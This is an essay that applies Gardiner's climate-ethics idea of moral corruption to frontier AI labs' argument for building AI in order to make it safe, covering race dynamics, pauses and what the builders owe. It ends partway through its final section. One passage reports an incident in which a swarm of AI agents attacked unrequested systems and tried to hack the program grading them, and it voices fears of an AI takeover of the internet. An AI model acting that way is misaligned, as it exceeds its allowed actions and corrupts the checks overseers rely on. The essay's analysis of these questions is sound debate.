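# Whether AI safety research can become a rationalization for building advanced AI

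## The question and the idea of moral corruption

Several of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also warn that it could cause a catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since built more capable systems. They also employ researchers to make those systems safe, and that work is often part of the answer when critics ask why a company would build something it thinks is so dangerous.

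Anthropic believes that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, but develops it anyway. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, calls this position "peculiar" but denies that it is a contradiction, describing it as "a calculated bet". The document argues that if powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. It adds that commercial success is central to the mission because it lets the company do research on the most capable models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

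The case for building dangerous AI safely may be sound, but an AI company has strong motives to believe it, because it permits what the company's founders, staff and investors want for other reasons. A rationalization is a reason that people adopt because it permits what they already want to do. The question is whether the case for building dangerous AI safely is a rationalization or a justification. Its convenience alone does not settle this, since some convenient arguments are correct.

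A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. AI safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Part of it is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Researchers also test models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour, and build safeguards such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than any human in nearly every field, because people might be unable to correct such a system if its aims were wrong.

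Labs race when each tries to reach the next level of capability before its rivals, which gives each a reason to cut short any precaution that takes time. This happens even if no lab wants a race, as long as each expects the others to keep going. The alternative is capability restraint, which means limiting or halting the development of more powerful AI, alone or by agreement.

### An argument from climate policy

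Much the same reasoning appeared in a debate about the climate. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a climate scientist and Nobel laureate, published an article on injecting sulphate particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth. This is a form of geoengineering, the intentional manipulation of the environment on a global scale. Crutzen thought that cutting greenhouse gas emissions was by far the better course, but he judged the efforts so far "grossly unsuccessful" and saw little reason to hope they would improve. Global emissions had indeed risen from about 6.2 to 8.0 billion tonnes of carbon a year between 1990 and 2005. He concluded that scientists should study geoengineering now, in case the world came to need it.

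In *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner shared Crutzen's gloom about emissions but distrusted the conclusion, partly because of the people it suited. He thought the present generation, above all in rich countries, was especially vulnerable to what he calls moral corruption, which he defines as "the subversion of our moral discourse to our own ends". People who reason this way still talk about duty, harm and fairness, but their conclusions keep matching their interests.

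Gardiner takes his epigraph from Benjamin Franklin's autobiography. The young Franklin, then a vegetarian on principle, smelled fresh cod frying, remembered that cod eat smaller fish, and decided that he could therefore eat cod. He remarked that it is convenient to be a reasonable creature, because one can always "find or make a Reason" for whatever one already wants to do. Franklin noticed that he was rationalizing, but the cases in which nobody notices are more troubling.

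In an earlier article, *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006), Gardiner listed eight ways moral corruption can occur: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. He focused on selective attention. A politician who wants to delay can stress scientific uncertainty and the cost of cutting emissions, and pass quickly over the scientific consensus and the claims of later generations. Every point may be true, and the fault in how they were chosen is hard to detect from any single statement. A generation that reasons this way can negotiate weak agreements and celebrate them as achievements without having to admit, even to itself, that it is exploiting its position.

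*Geoengineering Governance* (Wells, 2020), a doctoral thesis in political theory, lists the recurring features of moral corruption found in Gardiner's later book on the subject. The morally corrupt deceive themselves in ways that serve their self-interest, narrowly understood. Their victims cannot effectively resist. The terms of debate shift, so that people stop asking the right questions, and commitment to moral norms weakens. Wells treats these features as marks of the central cases rather than as a strict definition, so a few of them may be present where moral corruption is not. An observer can therefore use the concept to decide where to look for bad reasoning, but judging any particular argument still requires examining it.

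### Three storms

Gardiner argues that climate change makes people so prone to moral corruption because it combines three separate obstacles to ethical action. He calls it a "perfect moral storm," after Sebastian Junger's book *The Perfect Storm*, about a fishing boat caught where three storms met.

The global storm arises because causes and effects spread across the world while power to act stays divided among states. Emissions from any country affect the climate everywhere. The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, a situation that two claims describe:

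- Each country would rather have every country cut emissions than have none do so.
- Whatever the others do, each country does better for itself by not cutting.

If every country then follows its own interest, they all end up with an outcome they like less. Parties to such a dilemma can often escape it by agreeing to penalize cheating, but no global institution can reliably penalize states. The poorest countries, which did least to cause the problem and will probably suffer first, are also badly placed to hold the rich ones to account.

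The intergenerational storm comes from delay. Gardiner notes that 10 to 15 per cent of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for ten thousand years. Burning fuel provides cheap energy immediately, while much of the harm falls on people not yet born. He calls the resulting temptation "intergenerational buck-passing". This problem is harder to solve than the prisoner's dilemma, because generations that never coexist cannot bargain with each other, return favours or punish. Every generation except the first would prefer that all of them had shown restraint. The first bears the burden of its own restraint and gains nothing from that of its successors. If it does not start, the next generation inherits the same incentives and a worse climate.

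The theoretical storm is that philosophers and economists lack convincing accounts of what people owe to distant descendants, how to act under deep scientific uncertainty, and how to value animals and the rest of nature. This makes bad arguments easier to defend, because people can find some respectable support for almost any conclusion.

Together the three give the affluent a motive to pass on the burden of climate change, little chance of being held accountable, and intellectual cover. Gardiner extends the suspicion to scholars. He wonders whether the model of climate change as a bargaining problem among states has been so popular partly because it directs attention to the conduct of other countries and away from future generations.

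### The Arm the Future argument

Unlike Crutzen, some enthusiasts argued for geoengineering simply because it was cheap. Gardiner replies that they counted the cost of delivering the sulphur but ignored the side effects, like a patient deciding on brain surgery based on the price of the knife. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, proposed allowing unrestricted research but placing a moratorium on testing and deployment. Gardiner doubts that research stays so separate from deployment. Big projects tend to be completed once they have started, partly because people dislike wasting what they have spent and partly because the work creates institutions with an interest in continuing it.

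What remained was a lesser-evil argument, one in which a bad option is permissible because the only alternative is worse. Gardiner calls this version the Arm the Future argument and sets it out in nine steps, which in plainer words run as follows:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best way to deal with climate change.
2. Over the past fifteen years or so, the world has made little progress in cutting them.
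3. Little suggests that this will change in the near future.
4. Without very large cuts soon, people may at some point, probably fifty years or more from now, have to choose between letting a catastrophe happen and geoengineering.
5. Both options are bad.
6. Geoengineering is the less bad of the two.
7. So if people do face that choice, they should choose geoengineering.
8. They will not be able to choose it unless scientists begin serious research soon.
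9. So scientists should begin that research now.

The first three steps rule out the best option without any claim that another is better. Steps 4 to 7 describe an emergency and rank the two ways out of it. The last two use the conclusion about this imagined future as a reason to fund a research programme now.

Gardiner grants that this argument is much better than its predecessors. Its supporters admit that geoengineering is bad and accept the burden of defending it. They offer a weighty reason, preventing a catastrophe, and can present the research as a service to future generations. Gardiner challenges the argument on three points: whether the imagined emergency is the relevant one, whether other options exist, and what people owe when their own failure brings the emergency on. He also gives reasons for caution that apply before anyone examines its premises.

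People claim exceptional circumstances partly to win an exemption from the ordinary rules, and nearly everyone has at some time wanted one. Despots declare emergencies for the same reason. Lesser-evil arguments also tend to be brief. Writers on geoengineering often assert in a sentence or two that it would be the lesser evil, without describing either option fully or explaining the ranking. Rich people alive today will welcome an argument that lightens their duties, so it will probably get less checking than it needs. Geoengineering research would require them to fund it, while cutting emissions would require them to change how they live.

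Gardiner uses a parallel case to show how much an argument of this form can justify. Unchecked climate change may plunge the world into chaos. A family might then have to choose between starving and fighting for survival, and fighting is the lesser evil. The family will fight badly if it hasn't prepared, so it should start now, perhaps by taking the children out of school to train them in wilderness survival and combat. This reasoning closely matches the Arm the Future argument. Yet Gardiner thinks a family that devoted itself to this plan while there was still time to prevent the chaos would be evading its responsibilities.

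None of this refutes Crutzen, because an argument can have true premises even if it has a suspicious history or serves the interests of the person making it. In *Picking Our Poison*, Freiman (2022) replies to Gardiner by defending geoengineering when the alternative is a climate catastrophe. Gardiner's suspicion is a reason to check such arguments more carefully, especially for the people who stand to benefit from them.

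Moral corruption distorts people's judgement about what they owe to others, or about how strong their own case is. Moral hazard, which often comes up in the same debates, is instead a change in incentives. When something shields people from the consequences of a risk, they guard against it less carefully, though they may be thinking quite clearly.

A related argument about AI would also hold if everyone involved reasoned with perfect honesty. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk on her hands helps her climb higher, so she falls from a height that may kill her instead of from four feet. Similarly, if an AI system is sure to fail eventually, and each safety measure only postpones the failure until the system is more powerful, the measures make the outcome worse. The argument depends on both assumptions, and many safety researchers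 would reject the assumption that failure is certain.

### Which of the storms reach AI

Gardiner (2013) did not confine his model to the climate, and writes in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm* of "other perfect storms in the future". At least one philosopher has applied the image to AI. Kaas (2024) argues in *The perfect technological storm* that opaque systems, excessive trust in machines and confusion over who is responsible can lull people into leaving moral decisions to computers. Kaas's argument concerns the people who use AI. No one appears to have published an extended application of Gardiner's argument to the companies that build it, so the application has to be reconstructed from what the labs and their critics have said, and the argument fits the companies better in some respects than in others.

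The global storm has a close counterpart in AI. A model trained in California can do harm anywhere. Several companies and at least two great powers, the United States and China, are pushing development forward, and no institution can make all of them stop. People in most countries have no say in what the labs build, though they would share in any catastrophe. Their position resembles that of the poorer countries in climate policy.

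It is less clear whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Gardiner discusses another game, the stag hunt, which two of his critics, Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler, had urged him to consider. Each hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag, which is worth more to everyone, takes the whole group. A hunter will stay if he expects the others to stay, but will go after a hare if he expects them to leave. For labs, restraint would be the stag and building would be the hare. The stag hunt ranks the possible outcomes differently from the prisoner's dilemma.

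| Outcome for one lab | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Every lab holds back | Second best | Best |
| It builds while the others hold back | Best | Second best |
| Every lab builds | Third best | Second best |
| It holds back while the others build | Worst | Worst |

A lab's reasons for building depend on what it believes about the race. If it expects the winner to grow rich and survive, it is in a prisoner's dilemma and would build even if its rivals stopped. If it thinks a hurried superintelligence might kill everyone, including its own staff, it should prefer that all labs hold back, and lacks only the assurance that the others will. Askell and colleagues make their bet on the condition that powerful AI is coming "regardless", which sounds like the second case, in which Anthropic builds because it expects others to build. But a company in the first case would have good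 reason to say the same thing, because it is the more sympathetic position.

Selective attention is a danger here too. People who talk about a race can blame the problem on their rivals' conduct, much as the bargaining model of climate change blames it on the conduct of other countries. The race is real, but it is also the part of the situation that most easily excuses the person describing it.

The theoretical storm may be stronger in AI than in climate policy. Governments negotiating over emissions can start from a broad scientific consensus about what greenhouse gases do. Experts on AI disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all, and no one has an agreed method for establishing that a very capable system is safe. It is at least as hard to decide how large a chance of disaster is worth accepting for the sake of cured diseases and economic growth, and who may accept it on behalf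 of everyone else. Askell and colleagues acknowledge, to their credit, that parts of their current thinking will probably look misguided later, and perhaps deeply wrong. Self-serving mistakes are hardest to notice under this kind of uncertainty.

The intergenerational storm fits AI development least well. Most people who fear a disaster from advanced AI expect it, if it comes, within years or decades, and it would harm the builders and their children along with everyone else. In a note on geoengineering, Gardiner says that a risky attempt to buy time can hardly count as passing the buck to future people if it mainly threatens people alive now. On this point the labs are in a better position than the rich polluters in his account, because people who expect to live with the consequences of a mistake have a reason to avoid it that polluters lack when the damage arrives two hundred years later.

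Some of the temptation remains in another form, because the founders and early employees of a frontier lab get a large share of the gains from success, in money, influence and the excitement of the work, while the loss from a catastrophe would be spread over eight billion people. A gamble can therefore look acceptable to someone inside the company and unacceptable to most of the people exposed to it, even though the insider would die in the same disaster. Human extinction would also prevent future people from existing, and they are as unable to object to a lab's decision as to a coal plant's emissions.

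## The argument for building AI in order to make it safe

Three AI companies have used a version of this argument to justify their existence. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address the technology's effects on society well, because safety and policy advocacy alone would not be enough. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers without access to such systems would make little progress on them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024. They announced that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

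Combined with the labs' later statements, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. It would be best if nobody built superintelligence before people knew how to do it safely.
2. Attempts at restraint are failing and will probably go on failing.
3. So someone will build it, whatever any one careful developer does.
4. It is better for careful people to build it than for careless people to do so.
5. Useful safety research, and influence over rivals and governments, require a place at the frontier.
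6. So careful people should build AI at the frontier.

This closely resembles the Arm the Future argument, but the labs concede less than Crutzen did. Askell and colleagues write that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build it first, he expects great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. On this view, building AI is both the lesser evil and worthwhile for its benefits. These two justifications need separate tests, because proof that the world could agree on a pause would undermine the lesser-evil justification but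 not the one based on benefits.

Labs sometimes state the third premise more strongly than they need to. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes humanity as entering a passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies develop where there is money to be made and regulation changes what makes money. The argument can survive this objection because it needs only the weaker claim that superintelligence would still arrive, and probably in worse hands, if one careful lab stayed out.

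A company at the frontier gains influence as well as capable models to study. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, which summarizes Anthropic's strategy from the outside, calls this influence "a seat at the table". The founders of Safe Superintelligence also wanted to build capable models, but they promised to work on a single product and to shield that work from short-term commercial pressure. So one can accept that safety research needs frontier models and still doubt that it needs a company that sells them.

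The six steps leave out something important. A careful lab may be safer than its rivals and still make the world more dangerous, because its presence can push the others to hurry. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is *r* if the careful lab stays out. If it enters, it reaches superintelligence first with probability *q*, and its system then causes a catastrophe with probability *c*. Otherwise a rival gets there first, with a risk of *r′*, which may differ from *r* because the careful lab has changed how its rivals behave. Entering lowers the total risk only if

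*qc* + (1 − *q*)*r′* < *r*.

The total risk depends heavily on how the rivals respond. Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 20 per cent, *c* is 10 per cent and *q* is one in three. If the rivals don't change their behaviour, the total falls to about 17 per cent. If they hurry to compete and their risk rises to 25 per cent, the total is 20 per cent and the careful lab has achieved nothing, even though it is far safer than they are. If they copy its precautions and their risk falls to 15 per cent, the total drops to about 13 per cent. These calculations accept the labs' third premise, because they assume that somebody builds superintelligence in every case.

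### The race to the top

Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for the way a careful lab improves its rivals. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that the lab publishes. Its responsible practices attract good staff, which puts pressure on competitors to match them, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the term means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

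Amodei says that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, despite many mistakes.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. CA23 expects it to pause there and use its lead over rivals for alignment research, then to let AI systems finish building far more capable successors and gamble on a pivotal act, a single decisive move that permanently changes the world's prospects. CA23 thinks this plan is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month.

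CA23 also makes a case for the plan before attacking it. It argues that lasting safety from existential catastrophe is very hard to achieve, and that few others have laid out a complete plan for achieving it. It also says that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic's models show fewer everyday alignment failures than OpenAI's. CA23 adds that the strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. That point helps Anthropic less than it seems to, because a company that thought the risk was negligible could hardly say it was building AI to reduce it.

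The evidence that rivals copy safety practices is suggestive but thin. Amodei's account of recruitment is the recollection of an executive with a stake in the answer. CA23's agreement is stronger evidence because it comes from a critic, who grants that Anthropic has probably made some competitors' practices better. The clearest public example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023 to set out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tie stronger safeguards to tests for dangerous abilities.

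Anthropic's example may not have prompted the other two frameworks. An independent testing group called ARC Evals, now METR, was promoting such policies and helped Anthropic with its own. The British government had also asked the leading labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. A sardonic post, *Anthropic has solved alignment*, goes further, denying that competitors ever adopted similar commitments. This overlooks the two frameworks, but it is more accurate about a promise to stop even if rivals did not, which Anthropic itself dropped from the third version of its policy. The record supports the modest claim that rivals will match a practice when it demands fairly little of them and when governments or recruits are also asking for it.

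### Whether building brings on the emergency

Gardiner's first challenge to the Arm the Future argument is that its supporters may be preparing for the wrong emergency, or helping to cause the one they fear. They treat geoengineering research as if it had no effect on whether the world will need geoengineering. Many people worry that the research would make that need more likely, because politicians who expect a technical remedy have less reason to cut emissions. Gardiner thinks that if the research would help create the emergency meant to justify it, that might be a strong reason to limit it.

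The history of the frontier labs gives this challenge some support. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders did not take the risks seriously enough, as Amodei explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. Both times, people who worried about a careless developer responded by creating another competitor. Amodei described the years since as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running a lab. Even if that comparison showed that Anthropic behaves better than OpenAI, it could not show that the world is safer with both companies than with OpenAI alone, because each reacts to what the other does.

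The best reply is that one lab's withdrawal would change little. Its customers, investors and staff would move to other labs, which would continue with one fewer cautious competitor. An episode from 2022 supports this. Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but held it back. The commercial race began anyway, perhaps a few months later than it otherwise would have. A lab that was wrong to join the race might still be right to stay in it, if leaving now would not undo the effect of joining.

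This reply is strongest for a small lab, but the race to the top works best for a leading one. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026 and was preparing to go public on talk of a $30 trillion market. A leading company sets the pace that others try to match, so its defenders can no longer argue that it makes little difference to the speed of the race. They can argue that its good influence outweighs its effect on speed, but then they need evidence about the size of both.

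Gardiner also asks whether the emergency people imagine is the most relevant one. The emergency in the labs' argument is a careless rival on the verge of superintelligence, but a careful lab could also lose control of its own system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He refuses to treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

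Nobody can simply assume, then, that the careful lab's own risk, *c* in the inequality above, is small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment is much harder than Amodei thinks, careful and careless labs might be almost equally dangerous, and the fourth premise would give the conclusion little support.

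### Options that the argument leaves out

Gardiner uses the example of a child drowning in a pond to show that supporters of the Arm the Future argument reason as if the emergency had already arrived, though they admit that it has not. A person who sees the child drowning should pull the child out without stopping to ask how the accident happened, but someone who only expects that children may fall in has time to build a wall. Even if governments fail to regulate emissions, they could fund a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap, stockpile solar panels for rapid use, or set up an international scheme for climate refugees. None of these is an evil in any sense, so they should be considered before geoengineering.

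The equivalent of the wall in AI would be an agreement to slow down or stop, with a way to verify compliance. Such an agreement looked less far-fetched in 2026 than before. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, reported that Anthropic had called in June for an international AI arms control regime. The AI Futures Project notes in *How to pace the US frontier* that more than 1,000 frontier lab employees later signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace development. In September Amodei proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on limits, with government support, and that the United States seek coordination with China. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

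These statements bear on the second premise. If the heads of several leading labs say that they want to slow down together, restraint may be failing partly because each is waiting for the others, as in the stag hunt. However, none of these executives had to stop training anything to voice support for a proposal, so their statements are weak evidence that they would slow down.

In response to the charge that labs dismissed restraint too early, Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for labs to pause for six months, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If a society can delay for only a year or two, he thinks it should do so when models are capable enough for researchers to learn something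 from them but not yet capable enough to be catastrophic.

This is a good answer for alignment research, but governments could have used an earlier delay to write laws or work out how to verify a treaty. A delay would also have disappointed fewer people in 2023, when the labs had fewer investors. Amodei accepts in 2026 that society needs time to deliberate about AI, and that need did not depend on what researchers could learn from the models of 2023.

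The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends careful building as a fallback. His Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. Plan C is for a world in which nobody can get one. Under Plan C, the leading cautious labs pause together for as long as their lead lasts, perhaps two months or six, and use the time for alignment research with the help of very advanced AI. Just before other labs catch up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better. He objects to people who insist that every cautious lab must stop at once, because they would give up Plan C for a tiny improvement in the odds of Plan A.

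Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that this overlooks a better kind of pause, in which one lab stops its frontier training and moves the staff to alignment and product work. The lab defines the pause in its own terms, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone. If the others do not follow, it resumes training, having lost ground only temporarily. In return, it may gain the assurance that the stag hunters lack. A lab that has never tried this, or explained in detail why it would fail, has not shown that building is the only alternative to surrender. But if CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead is under a month, even a short pause would use it up.

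### What the builders owe

In his third challenge, Gardiner distinguishes preparing for an emergency from preparing for an emergency that one's own wrongdoing will cause. Writers on geoengineering often say that "we" may have to choose it, which hides that the present generation would create the crisis and a later one would face the choice. People who put others in a terrible position cannot meet their obligations just by supplying an evil way out. They must also help their victims find a better one and compensate them. Gardiner suggests that they might even have to take graver risks themselves, for example by trying geoengineering in their own lifetimes.

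Some of the labs' language blurs responsibility in the same way. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," but his own company is one of the few developing the technology that would provide it. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) admits that he does not know whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone if one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is sure that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to require it.

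In October 2026 Amodei replied to the critic Nathan Calvin by listing choices that had cost Anthropic money. He said the company had delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, and backed SB 53, a California law on the safety of frontier models, when that was politically risky. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) puts the Mythos delay at four months. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the company had put 5 per cent of its stock into a public benefit fund. Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called those ordinary business.

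One of these sacrifices, delaying a model, makes the company's own product safer, which anyone building something dangerous should do anyway. Supporting a law that binds every lab and publicly calling for a slower pace come closer to what Soares asks for. But the compute deals add to the pressure that makes restraint difficult.

Anthropic's best reply is that Gardiner's challenge assumes wrongdoing. The company did not start the race, and if joining was justified, it has no moral failure to make up for. But people can owe something even when they have acted rightly. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin to survive. The hiker does nothing wrong but must still pay the owner for the damage. Frontier labs impose a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, and nobody could compensate them after an extinction. So the labs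 have to provide whatever they owe in advance, by reducing the danger, sharing the gains and giving outsiders some real say.

### In defence of the lesser evil

Gardiner's suspicion of lesser-evil arguments can go too far. He discusses a version of Kant's case in which a Nazi stormtrooper asks a householder whether Jews are hiding in the house. They are, and almost everyone thinks the householder should lie. Someone who told the truth to keep a personal record of honesty would be putting that record above other people's lives. The philosopher Helen Frowe argued in 2018 that people with a lesser-evil justification for causing harm are usually required to act on it, unless doing so would demand too great a sacrifice from them. If the labs' premises are true, staying out of AI might be the self-indulgent choice.

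Bernard Williams, whose work Gardiner draws on, described a case closer to AI. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, needs work and hears of a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and advance the research faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this answer failed to take seriously how much George's convictions matter to what he should do. Many people still side with the utilitarian, because George's refusal would not help anyone the weapons might kill.

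George's case fits some people at frontier labs better than others. He would fill a post that already exists, as would, roughly, a safety researcher like Joe Carlsmith (2025), who gave his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. The founder of a lab creates new posts and fills them with talented people, some of whom would otherwise have worked on something else. Someone else would take George's job if he turned it down, but if a founder decided not to start a lab, someone else might not start one in its place.

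The lesser-evil argument is easier to accept for AI than for geoengineering. Cooling the planet with sulphates might save some people by harming others, for instance by changing rainfall, and Gardiner thinks that those who chose it might find the harm to innocent people hard to live with. A careful AI lab endangers almost the same people as a careless one would, so if its presence really lowers the overall risk, nearly everyone on Earth has better prospects and nobody has to lose for others to gain. The difficulty is establishing whether the risk has fallen, because the people who judge this are mostly those who want to build AI.

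### Consistent assumptions about other people

Gardiner finds the pessimism behind the Arm the Future argument oddly selective. Its supporters seem to believe that cutting emissions, developing clean energy and compensating the victims are politically hopeless, yet they expect a moderate research programme to succeed. Britta Clark (2023), in *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering*, finds this kind of inconsistency on both sides of the debate. Supporters of research expect rich countries to neglect their duty to cut emissions, but assume that the same countries will keep cutting once they have a cheap way to cool the planet. Opponents make the reverse mistake. In a 2022 letter, more than 60 academics argued that the present world order is unfit to control geoengineering fairly, but that the world could still decarbonize if it took the right steps.

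Joshua Horton and David Keith, who support geoengineering research, avoid part of the problem by assuming throughout that rich countries act in their own interest. They argue that geoengineering might still help poor countries as a by-product. Clark accepts that their argument is consistent so far. But the same assumption implies that rich countries would cut emissions more slowly once they had the technology, and a consistent supporter has to count that as a drawback.

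Advocates of careful building face a similar test, because they expect rivals to ignore calls for restraint but copy good safety practices. Amodei, whose explanation resembles Horton and Keith's, compares the race to the top to Adam Smith's invisible hand, in that companies copy whatever wins them recruits and customers. Self-interested rivals could indeed refuse to stop and still publish their test results. But self-interest leads companies to copy only profitable practices, and holding back a finished model while competitors sell theirs is usually unprofitable. Plan C depends on some lab doing exactly that when its lead is more valuable than ever. Its supporters must therefore assume that the careful lab will behave much better than they expect anyone else to.

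Advocates of a pause can be inconsistent too. They might argue that governments are too weak or too close to industry to make the labs build safely, and then ask those governments to negotiate and enforce a worldwide halt. Clark allows different assumptions about different situations if people can justify the difference. Here, they could argue that inspectors could probably detect an enormous training run more easily than they could tell whether the finished system was safe. That justification would weaken if developers learned to train dangerous systems with much less hardware. People who want one lab to stop as an example have a further problem, since they often describe its rivals as too reckless to be influenced by examples. Irving's proposal avoids this problem by letting the lab resume.

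Clark recommends assuming that powerful people will go on pursuing what they take to be their own interests. But she says the head of a fossil-fuel company cannot justify her own conduct by predicting that fossil-fuel executives will keep behaving badly, because she is one of the people who make the prediction true. This restriction matters a great deal for AI. Clark takes the idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who asked whether an argument still works when particular people present it. Cohen's best-known example is a kidnapper who tells the parents that children should be with their parents, that they will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend could give the parents the same advice in good faith, but the kidnapper is using it to threaten them.

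A lab executive who predicts that other labs will build superintelligence anyway is not in the kidnapper's position. Amodei can fairly cite what OpenAI or a Chinese company will do, but not the pace of the race as a plain fact about the world, because his own company helps set it. The heads of the leading labs also cannot all excuse themselves by pointing at one another, because together they are most of the race. If each would sincerely prefer that everyone slowed down, the argument justifies building only while they are trying hard to reach an agreement to do so.

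Clark also thinks people should stop comparing a bad future with an ideal one. For geoengineering, she would compare inadequate emissions cuts without the technology with even slower cuts but some ability to limit the damage with it. The equivalent choice in AI is between a somewhat slower race led by less careful companies and a faster one that includes labs like Anthropic, along with whatever safety techniques and laws those labs bring about. Nobody has measured either option well enough to settle which is better.

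### Where the comparison with geoengineering breaks down

Some of the differences between the two cases favour the labs. Sulphate injection would at best offset a harm, while AI may cure diseases and make poor countries richer. Amodei also expects AI systems to be among the best defences against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

The main difference between geoengineering research and AI safety research counts against the AI labs. Geoengineering research produces almost no emissions, and someone other than the researchers would decide later whether to use the results. Gardiner feared that research would create momentum towards deployment, but the two are at least separate activities. At a frontier lab they overlap from the start. Safety researchers often work on the company's most capable models, which it trains both to study and to sell. A technique that makes a model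 more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the sales pay for the safety team and for the next, more powerful model. A closer climate parallel would be an oil company that funded geoengineering research by drilling more wells.

Crutzen concluded only that scientists should begin research, while the labs conclude that they should build more of the dangerous technology. Each premise in the labs' argument therefore needs stronger support than its counterpart in the climate case.

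Defenders reply that researchers cannot study a dangerous kind of AI without an example of it. More capable models may well fail in new ways, as Anthropic argued in 2023, and researchers will eventually need them. But Amodei describes the current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into building AI well, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If researchers can already learn more from existing models than they have time for, safety research is a reason to slow down. The case for training the next model now then has to rest on its benefits, on revenue and influence, or on what rivals will do.

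## How to tell a rationalization from a justification

Suppose two researchers join the safety team of the same frontier lab. Both give the same argument, that someone will build superintelligence and careful people should be among the builders. One spent months testing that argument and would have turned the job down if it had failed. The other wanted the salary and the excitement, and stopped looking for reasons after finding one that sounded respectable. The argument is a justification for the first researcher and a rationalization for the second.

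A person has a justification for a conclusion when their reasons support it strongly enough to warrant their confidence, and they believe it because of those reasons. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) define rationalization as a process in which a person favours a conclusion because of some factor, such as self-interest, that is poor evidence for it. That factor then biases their search for supporting reasons, and they leave it out of the reasons they finally give.

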